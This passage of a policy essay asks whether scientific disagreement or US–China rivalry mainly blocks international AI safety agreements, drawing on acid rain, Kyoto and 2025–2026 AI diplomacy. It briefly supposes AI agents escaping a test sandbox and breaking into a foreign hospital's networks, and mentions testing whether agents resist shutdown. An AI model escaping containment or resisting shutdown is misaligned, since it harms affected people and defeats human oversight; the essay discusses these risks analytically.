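The uncertainty was real, because researchers could measure the acid in a lake but could not trace it to a particular chimney in Ohio or say exactly how much a given cut would help. The evidence improved in 1983, when the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, found that cutting emissions across eastern North America would reduce acid deposition roughly in proportion. That year, scientists whom the White House had asked to review the subject recommended starting the cuts without waiting for complete knowledge.

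William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, wanted a limited programme of emissions cuts. David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, objected to the cost. In January 1984 Reagan announced a large increase in spending on acid rain research and no cuts. Canada kept asking for cuts, and in 1986 special envoys from both countries reported that acid rain was a serious problem on both sides of the border. Reagan endorsed their proposal to develop cleaner ways of burning coal, but he still did not require power plants to cut their emissions.

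Reagan held his position despite a good deal of new evidence, which is clearly one of the signs. But he also funded research, through a ten-year programme that Congress had set up in 1980 and that eventually cost about half a billion dollars. The cuts then under discussion would have cost power companies billions of dollars every year. This suggests that funding research is weak evidence of sincerity when the research is cheap compared with the action it postpones.

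The programme found less damage to forests than many people had feared, so a sceptic can fairly say that Reagan was right to want more research. But the research did not decide the matter. George H. W. Bush had promised emissions cuts in his 1988 campaign, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state affected by the pollution, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Congress required the cuts in 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment, and the United States and Canada signed their agreement in March 1991, while scientists were still arguing about the extent of the damage.

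### The Kyoto letter and the Luntz memo

In March 2001, President George W. Bush wrote to four Republican senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. His stated objections were that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and that it would harm the American economy. He did cite "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about climate change, but as a reason for not keeping his campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants.

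Scientific doubt added to existing arguments for keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy, so a president who fully accepted the climate science would still have struggled to get Kyoto ratified.

Two months after the letter, the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. In June, the scientists reported that greenhouse gases from human activity were accumulating and temperatures were rising, though they could not rule out that natural variation explained a significant part of the change. In a speech a few days later, Bush accepted the main finding, listed what scientists did not know, and continued to reject Kyoto. His continued opposition does not show that he was insincere, because the review did not address China's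 exemption or the cost to the economy, and a sincere opponent of the treaty would have done the same.

The standard of proof is harder to defend. In November 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. Nobody in the administration proposed a 1% rule for climate change. Terrorists act within months, while the climate changes over decades, which leaves more time to learn. That justifies some difference in the standard of proof, but hardly one this large.

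The best evidence of a deliberate strategy came from outside the government. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising Republican politicians how to talk about the environment. He warned that voters would change their minds about global warming if they came to believe that scientists had settled the question, so he advised Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He also acknowledged that the scientific debate was closing against them.

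Documents like this are rare because people who use doubt as an excuse have little reason to say so in writing. The memo shows that a professional opinion researcher thought visible disagreement among scientists was politically valuable and worth prolonging. It does not show why Bush wrote what he did, because it dates from a year after his letter and gives advice to a party.

### American refusals before the summer of 2026

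The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and since early 2025 it has turned down several invitations to join international efforts on AI. Vice President JD Vance signaled this stance at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He told other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

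Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that Vance objected on economic grounds, warning that too much regulation could cripple a fast-growing industry. Towards the end of the speech he acknowledged that safety concerns matter, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe, and Britain did not sign it either. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It, US Won't Join International Treaty* overstates what the refusal meant, because the declaration was a non-binding statement of principles.

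A year later, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States had asked for a recorded vote and raised its objection "with sovereignty in mind", according to the UN record. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace also accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide this century's economic and strategic competition.

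The American objection was to the UN and had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. It applies rather poorly to the panel, whose members assess research and may not recommend policy. A government that sincerely wanted scientists to learn more about AI might have welcomed an annual summary by 40 of them. But the UN's climate assessments prepared the way for climate treaties, so an American official who disliked the idea of a global AI treaty had some reason to oppose the panel at the start.

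In the same month, the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, which China, Britain and the European Union all supported. The US Commerce Department had backed the first edition. Bengio said that American officials had sent comments on drafts of the second but would not sign the final version. They gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist who asked for one. The government had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization a few weeks earlier, so it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general. Without a stated reason, it is unclear whether the government was using scientific doubt as an excuse.

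### "I am the Hoax Buster"

After the July hack of Hugging Face and the warnings of early September, the Trump administration could no longer dismiss AI safety as a European concern. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen. He also accepted that some regulation was necessary, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), but he did not describe any.

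Trump was much harsher the next day. In six social media posts, he called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX" and described himself as the "Hoax Buster". He compared the idea to the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his links to Russia, and called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" (all quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then phoned Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over speakerphone that robots would not take over.

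David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already attributed the warnings to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected to the coming elections and the threat that open-source AI poses to the big companies.

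Sacks is right that the worry has financial backers. Supporters of effective altruism helped to fund the AI Impacts survey, and Open Philanthropy paid for the eight-week collaboration between sceptics and worried forecasters. But a coordinated operation in September would have required Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, to cooperate in secret. All three called for more caution within days of each other, and a simpler explanation is that each had read about the same hack.

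### Dismissing the experts instead of citing them

Reagan's officials said that scientists did not yet know enough, and Luntz advised his party to say something similar. Both treated the opposing scientists' case as unproven. Trump's word "hoax" instead implies that the people giving the warning know it is false.

Sceptical scientists can dispute the risk without calling it a hoax. LeCun called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. Many researchers have also given extinction a substantial chance in anonymous surveys, where they had little to gain by pretending. They could all be mistaken, but it is very hard to believe that they are all taking part in a hoax.

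Much of the American record either resembles the hoax posts or gives reasons unrelated to the scientists. Vance talked about economic growth, and Lovelace about the UN's mandate. In their reported remarks, neither argued that the United States should wait because experts disagree. A scientific panel may be less able to change a government's position when that position does not rest on expert disagreement.

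| What a government says | Example | What it would take to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists do not know enough, so we should wait | The Reagan administration on acid rain | Better evidence, or more agreement among scientists |
| Nobody honest believes in this danger | Trump's posts of 14 September 2026 | Proof of sincerity, which scientists can hardly provide |
| The danger may be real, but limits would cost too much | Bush on power plants | A cheaper limit or a much higher estimate of the risk |
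| This organisation should not be involved | The vote on the UN panel | A different forum |

Only the argument in the top row depends directly on scientific disagreement. Trump's comparison with global warming shows this especially well, because he called warming a scam even though climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is causing it. If Hinton and LeCun issued a joint warning, he could dismiss that as a hoax too.

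Still, the public split makes such a dismissal more comfortable, so it can help even a government that never mentions the disagreement. Trump could call the head of the world's leading AI chipmaker and hear him agree that there was too much alarm. If every prominent figure in the industry had been worried, that call would have gone differently, and the crowd in Los Angeles might have found the president less convincing.

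Dismissing the danger also does harm abroad, whether or not the president means it. Helmut Schmidt hid his support for economic stimulus in 1978, and an American president might similarly fear AI but tell voters or investors the opposite. Chinese officials who read the president's posts have to guess what the president believes. If they conclude that Washington sees no danger, they should expect it to race, which in an assurance game gives them a reason to race as well.

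### The change of tone in October and November

The posts of 14 September were the low point. Later that month Trump invited AI executives to the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord that would in effect let the industry police itself. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the task force would consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list did not include scientists, and Trump's first stated goal for the task force was to keep America in the lead.

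In November, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI's risks were manageable and that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. Ten days later, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. In the same speech he said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

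Trump had given up the claim that there was nothing to worry about, since a danger that needs careful management is not a hoax. But he still opposed binding rules. This looks like the habit of keeping a position while the evidence changes, although the policy did shift a little. By then the administration had the voluntary accord, the task force and the incident channel with China, none of which it had at the start of September.

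It is unclear whether evidence about AI led Trump to soften his language. Data centres had become a major issue in the November elections, and AI was becoming a political liability for him. If he softened his language to please voters, he might harden it again when they lose interest. He would be a more reliable partner for an agreement if he had come to believe in the danger, but nobody outside the White House can tell whether he has.

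The other signs are mixed. Trump's choice of Huang as the expert to phone was one-sided. The sign of demanding research without funding it barely applies, because the administration has mostly argued against rules and seldom asked for more research first.

The Trump administration demands less proof of danger from China, or from a company it distrusts, than of danger from AI itself. A few days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The government had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In both cases, the administration restricted AI because of dangers that had not happened yet. Its defenders could answer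 that China is a known rival with an army, whereas no AI has ever taken over anything. They could add that export controls mainly burden other countries' companies, while a limit on training would burden American ones.

### A headline in the Global Times

Newspapers can present a scientific disagreement as settled without misquoting anyone. On 23 September 2026 the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, published Chen Xin's *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (2026). The headline translates as "AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts".

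The article is more careful than its headline. It opens by saying only that several members of the UN panel considered doomsday talk inadvisable. It quotes panel members Joëlle Barral and Maria Ressa on the tone of the debate, and reports Bengio's point that experts still differ about what they can infer from the evidence. None of the three refuted anything, but a reader who saw only the headline would think the UN had settled the question.

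Chen based the piece on a report by the news agency AFP, whose headline said the experts had warned against apocalyptic *rhetoric*. Two changes made the Chinese version more reassuring. It left out Bengio's call for a global discussion of the severity of the risks as well as the uncertainty, though the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News included that call in its version of the AFP report. It also added an ending from a different source, so an article about what UN scientists think closes with Huang, an American chip executive, putting the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%.

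The article shows how the same morning's remarks can reach the public in two countries as different news. American and Chinese officials who rely on press summaries may each misjudge what the other side's public has heard from scientists. The headline is not good evidence of Chinese policy, however. Editors everywhere write headlines that are stronger than the text, and the article kept the sentence that contradicts its headline, which a careful propagandist would have cut. Ten days earlier, China's minister of state security had himself warned that AI endangered the country's security.

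### When alarm is the excuse

Sceptics make the opposite accusation, that companies and officials exaggerate the danger to get rules they want for other reasons. Vance said in Paris that when a huge established company asks for safety regulation, the government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

If a safety licence cost $100 million a year, a company with revenues of $50 billion would pay 0.2% of them, while a start-up with revenues of $20 million could not pay at all. The licence would keep out every future competitor of the start-up's size, which may be worth more to the large company than the fee. Free models that anyone can download are a bigger threat to such a company than start-ups are, and a rule against releasing them would remove that threat too. An executive could sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that have these effects.

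Trump made the opposite argument against the same executives, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Yet asking for rules that would ruin their own companies would be evidence that the executives are sincere, and rules that would enrich the companies would not bankrupt them. Both charges could be true if each critic specified different rules. A licence that only large companies can afford might enrich them, while a long halt to training might ruin them.

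Trump's question also has an ordinary answer. A company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors that don't, so it may want a rule that slows everybody. Altman made this point when he endorsed a slower pace and asked for the government's help with international coordination. States in an assurance game have the same reason to want a treaty, and people don't generally assume that a government is lying when it asks for one.

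Governments can also use alarm about AI for other ends. If the United States and China both stopped training new models tomorrow, the country that was ahead would stay ahead, so the other would have good reason to ask whether the proposal was really about safety. A ban on selling chips to China slows a rival however AI develops, and an official who wanted that result could defend the ban by citing the dangers of AI. Chinese officials can do the same. When the minister of state security gave his warning, he singled out American models for their hacking abilities, a fair description that is also a convenient argument for using Chinese models.

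Someone who warns about misalignment risk but quotes only the highest estimates, or who would not change position after ten years without a serious incident, deserves the same suspicion as a government that quotes only sceptics. Warnings from people who keep building what they warn about are also open to question, including those from several of the chief executives who asked for a slowdown in September.

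The charge that warnings about AI are self-interested is much stronger against company executives than against others who are worried. University scientists such as Hinton and Bengio sell no models, and Coxon gave up his shares. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it benefits from it, so the sensible response is to check it through independent tests and incident reports. These would expose exaggerated alarm as readily as exaggerated reassurance. A government that believes companies are inventing the danger therefore has an especially strong reason to want such tests.

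### The reason Washington gives most often

The administration explains its refusals mainly by citing competition with China. Lovelace mentioned strategic competition when she opposed the UN panel. Trump said in September that America was ahead and that he wanted it to stay ahead, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. He has also argued that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks, presumably because the winner could set the rules.

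A president who put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5% and expected China to race could reasonably refuse to slow American companies down. He would be wrong only if the risk were higher than he thought or China were more willing to hold back. His critics tend to dispute his risk estimate, but his guess about China may matter just as much.

Trump has little evidence for that guess. He told CBS that China had no restrictions comparable to the ones he was resisting. But China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, including security assessments, though they deal more with content and social order than with keeping AI under human control.

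Fear of falling behind China is a reason to reject rules that bind only American companies, but not rules that would bind Chinese companies equally, unless China could break them without getting caught. Trump could have asked for such rules when Xi came to Washington on 24 September. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that he wrote that morning that AI would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also". If China did share his position, neither government wanted limits, and neither needed its scientists to disagree in order to refuse them. Otherwise, he had turned down an agreement before finding out whether China would accept one.

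## Whether disagreement or rivalry is the main obstacle

Several things besides expert disagreement could explain why there is no international agreement on AI. One is competition with China, Trump's usual reason for refusing limits on AI. Governments may also fear falling behind, protect their companies' profits, doubt that they could detect cheating, or distrust the motives of whoever proposes a limit. Chatham House, a London research institute, says a mixture of political and commercial causes makes cooperation on AI "near impossible". It also argues that agreements cannot proceed without shared assessments of risk.

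Each explanation predicts different behaviour.

| If the main obstacle were | Governments would |
|---|---|
| Expert disagreement | Accept binding limits on the dangers experts agree about, and respond alike to the same experts |
| Fear of falling behind | Reject limits that could cost them ground, and accept measures that could not |
| Commercial interest | Side with their largest AI companies, and soften when those companies ask for rules |
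| Inability to verify | Agree on the limits they want, then fail to agree on inspections |
| Distrust | Reject from a rival what they are willing to propose themselves |

### Three governments and the same experts

In September 2026, officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing could all read the warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, and could find scientists such as LeCun who rejected them. Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said he was worried about not winning the race, and that he put the American lead over China at about a year.

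Six days later Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, took the opposite side in her annual State of the Union address. She told the European Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too" (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*). But the industry was divided, and von der Leyen, like Trump, had chosen one side. The day before her speech, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build AI safely.

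Von der Leyen's proposals were modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the official list of initiatives, includes two that deal with the danger. The Commission would bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase, and would keep working with like-minded partners on testing models, verification and early warning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that she set no date for the meeting and named no companies.

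The European Union did have a law behind these words, because its AI Act already binds companies that sell advanced models in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Europe had put much of what Amodei was asking for into law in August 2025. But that law was negotiated over several years before the September warnings, and critics of the speech doubted that the Commission would go further. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for dealing with a system that nobody could show to be under control. Another campaigner complained that the Commission had been helping the technology industry loosen Europe's digital rules.

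European leaders spent more of their next discussion, in Dublin in November, on catching up. They talked about seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for which the Commission expects to raise about €30 billion, and put off AI governance until February 2027 (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). Chatham House puts the budget for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion. On 1 December, after another warning from Anthropic, EU ministers called for a global pact on AI safety, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, which summarises a Politico report. The call doesn't commit Europe to anything, and a pact would still have to be drafted.

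China's position was harder to read. On 14 September, reporters asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk for a slower pace. He answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). The next day he said it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control.

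Guo may have objected less to the warning than to the people giving it. Amodei had argued in the same appeal that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, so a Chinese official could easily interpret a request to slow down as a request that China stay behind. This fits the table's prediction for distrust, since Beijing was willing to raise the concern itself but rejected it when Americans raised it.

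Guo wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. He also pointed to a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates a list of risks and recommends ways to reduce them (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). But he announced no limit on how far or how fast Chinese developers could advance AI. Beijing gave up little by supporting the UN, because Washington had already opposed a UN panel that could not even recommend policy.

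Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasted Trump with Europe and China, describing both as wanting guardrails. The contrast matches what they said, but neither took on a new obligation that month, so it is weaker evidence about what they would have signed.

### Who had a lead to lose

All three governments faced the same disagreement among experts, so that disagreement cannot by itself explain why they responded differently. It may still have contributed to the overall outcome.

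The three differed in how much they stood to lose from a slowdown. Von der Leyen said in the same speech that Europe did not need to develop the most advanced AI to get the greatest value from it, so Europe would lose little if the laboratories slowed down. China was behind, at least by Trump's estimate, and a global limit would restrain the leading American laboratories first, so Trump would have been giving up a lead. Their positions are roughly what one would expect if fear of falling behind were decisive.

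The model by Roussel and colleagues does not fit perfectly, because in it the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake, which is the reverse of how the governments talked in September. China may have been racing regardless of what its officials said. Britain is harder to explain. It also trails the United States and China, but it refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, and Chatham House reports that its government has concentrated on attracting American investment instead of passing the AI rules it promised. Evidently, a country that is behind can care more about access to the leader's technology than about slowing the leader down.

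Commercial interest has shaped AI rules before. Worried about competitiveness, France and Germany got the EU to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. But in September, the heads of three leading American developers asked for a slower pace of AI development and Trump attacked the idea, so his position can't be explained simply as doing what AI companies wanted.

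He may have been doing what other companies wanted. Huang and Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, and anyone with money in chips, data centres or the stock market might too. But an explanation is hard to disprove when its supporters can cite whichever company agrees with the government. A fairer test would be to take a specific rule and find out which companies lobbied for it, what they stood to gain and whether officials changed the text to suit them.

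### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have found some common ground on AI since 2024, under two American presidents.

| When and where | What they agreed | Danger it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear war by machine error or machine choice |
| May 2026, Beijing | The two governments will hold talks on AI | Left open |
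| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | "Incidents", without a definition |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans take part in decisions on major military action | Autonomous use of force |

Presidents Biden and Xi did not need an opinion on misalignment to make the nuclear statement. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The system had no goals of its own. Requiring a human to make the decision protects against this kind of fault as well as against an AI that disobeys, so Hinton and LeCun could both support the rule.

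The Shenzhen agreement extends the same idea to other weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Generals have their own reasons to want this, since few would like to lose command to software. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on safety guardrails but does not describe any. It also reports Trump saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

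The September agreement comes closest to addressing misalignment. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as covering the risks of the two countries' increasingly powerful models. Both governments confirmed the incident channel afterwards, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, but before the summit American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, which could include a rogue agent but also an ordinary cyberattack (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

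Leaving the word undefined probably made it easier to agree. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a similar case in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. After the May summit, both governments announced "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". An official who dismisses the risk of losing control of AI and one who is deeply worried about it can both want a telephone line for emergencies.

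The ambiguity will be less useful when an official has to decide whether to call the other government. If AI agents from an American laboratory escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, an official who agrees with LeCun might see a badly secured sandbox, a matter for the laboratory's engineers, and not call Beijing. Chinese officials who then found the intruders might take them for an American attack. Expert disagreement could therefore stop the two governments from using the channel well, even though it did not stop them from creating it. They could reduce the problem by listing the events that require a call, such as any unauthorised access to the other country's networks, whatever the cause.

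### Dangers that experts do not dispute

If expert disagreement were the main obstacle, the United States and China should have cooperated much more on cyberattacks and biological weapons, where there is little dispute that AI could help an attacker. GCSP does find governments converging on these dangers. China's standards, South Korea's law and a draft American bill all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks before release, and California and New York require companies to report serious incidents.

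But each of these measures is domestic, and the American bill was still a discussion draft in July. The May protocol on keeping advanced models from terrorists is the nearest thing to a joint measure. Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a binding limit on its own developers in exchange for one from the other.

Cyberattacks show why agreeing on a danger may not be enough. In the interview where he praised the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He had no doubt about the threat, and he saw it as a reason to race. That is a serious problem for anyone who expects governments to cooperate once scientists agree. The problem is less serious for misalignment, because a lead over China would not protect Americans from their own AI if they lost control of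 it.

Events in the week of the Shenzhen summit also fit the view that fear of falling behind is the main obstacle. American officials tightened chip controls on the Monday to protect their lead, then a few days later accepted a promise on military AI that did not threaten it. The White House had set similar terms in September, when it agreed to talk but Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

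### Inspections and motives

Disputes over verification could easily prevent a treaty later, but Washington and Beijing have not yet reached that stage. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If this objection were the main obstacle, negotiators would by now have agreed on what to limit and be arguing about who may enter which data centre. Nothing the two governments have announced suggests that they have got that far.

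Their promise on military AI also shows that they will sometimes accept a commitment without inspections. A foreign observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. Both leaders made the promise anyway, perhaps because each wants to keep humans in charge of his own forces whatever the other does. A promise to stop training stronger models would be different, because each side would gain by breaking it.

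There is more direct evidence of distrust. Before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared China was getting ahead, and they expected tighter controls on Chinese AI whatever happened (Asia Times collected their reactions). The choice of negotiators may have encouraged this distrust. The first formal talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024, were a matter of diplomacy, science and technology, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Trade teams took over in 2026, and the analysis predicts that the talks will lean towards export controls. It also gives a sensible reason for the change, which is that trade officials already meet often. But after a year of bargaining over tariffs, those officials may treat a safety proposal as another concession to trade.

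Distrust is hard to separate from expert disagreement. If every leading scientist in both countries warned of losing control of AI, Guo would find it harder to call an American warning fear-mongering, because Chinese scientists would be saying the same. As long as scientists disagree, a foreign official can't tell from the science alone whether a warning is honest. Disagreement might therefore hinder cooperation in large part by making distrust more reasonable. This would be hard to detect in the record, because officials would talk about their rival's motives and never mention the scientists.

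### American and Chinese scientists before Congress

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders tried to get around this problem by bringing leading American and Chinese AI scientists together to discuss the danger. In his announcement, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, he said that the people building AI admit they may be unable to control it and that "this is what experts are telling us".

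Some experts are telling Sanders that, but he left out the ones who are not. This is the same selective quotation that makes a government's doubts suspicious. A legislator who later heard LeCun might feel misled. An event that included a sceptic from each country would have been harder to dismiss.

Such a meeting can still, unlike a survey, put legislators and scientists in the same room. An American legislator who assumes that Chinese scientists regard AI safety as a Western trick could hear one of them describe the same fear in person. However, a scientist who speaks in Washington does not speak for Beijing, and Sanders cannot commit the White House. There is no sign yet that the event changed policy. Both Stan and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, connect the September channel with Bessent's talks with Chinese officials, and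 neither mentions scientists.

### Competing to define the danger

Some people doubt that more scientific discussion would help, because governments compete over both the technology and the definition of the risk. In Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing asks why even survival cannot unite humanity if the threat is existential. According to the article, each power promotes the definition that suits it. Americans talk about existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, where they can use their experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a global public good, which implies that no small group of countries should manage it.

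On this view, a government reverses the usual order by first deciding what sort of rules it wants and then looking for the danger that would justify them. Disagreement among experts would give it a range of definitions to choose from, and would be as much an effect of rivalry as a cause of failed cooperation.

A year later, the American part of this account looks wrong. Trump's government was calling existential risk a hoax, while von der Leyen had adopted the language of Californian AI labs. If talk of extinction served American power, it is odd that his government dropped it. The Chinese part has held up better, since Guo spoke in the same answer of AI getting out of control and of the UN as the place to deal with it.

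The theory also does little to establish whether a danger is real. In the nineteenth century, Britain had commercial reasons to favour some definitions of a safe ship, but badly loaded ships sank whichever definition was used. Researchers can test whether an AI agent resists shutdown without first deciding whose definition of risk to adopt, and they would get the same result in China as in the United States.

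The Tsinghua scholar still wants governments to cooperate, but recommends that they stop seeking one framework for all AI risks and let different systems of rules compete, so that governments can see what works. This is good advice for problems that stay mostly within one country, such as biased hiring software, because other countries can copy the rules that succeed. But it offers little protection against loss of control of AI, which would also harm the countries with better rules.

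### What so few cases can show

The September comparison involves three governments and at least five possible causes. Europe, China and the United States also differ in many other ways, including their constitutions, industries and leaders. Naming any one difference as the cause is therefore a guess, though some guesses fit better than others.

Comparing the United States under two presidents removes some of these differences. Biden's officials held the Geneva talks and backed the first International AI Safety Report, while Trump's officials declined to back the second. Experts disagreed and China was a rival under both presidents, so neither fact explains the change. The obvious difference is the president, and presidents can weigh the same rivalry and the same expert disagreement differently.

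Disagreement and rivalry may also work together, so that removing either would be enough to allow cooperation. In that case, it makes little sense to ask which is the main obstacle. Suppose Brussels would accept limits if it put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, while Washington, with more to lose from them, would need 20%. If experts are split evenly between 2% and 30% and both governments settle on the average, 16%, only Brussels accepts limits. Washington would also accept them if all the experts moved to 30%, or if the rivalry eased and its threshold fell to 10%.

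The European case shows that a government can support guardrails while its scientists are divided. The evidence from cyberattacks suggests that rivalry is the larger obstacle to binding limits between the United States and China, since they have not agreed on any even where the danger is hardly disputed. But this evidence doesn't show how Washington would respond to a united expert warning about misalignment, because no government has received one.
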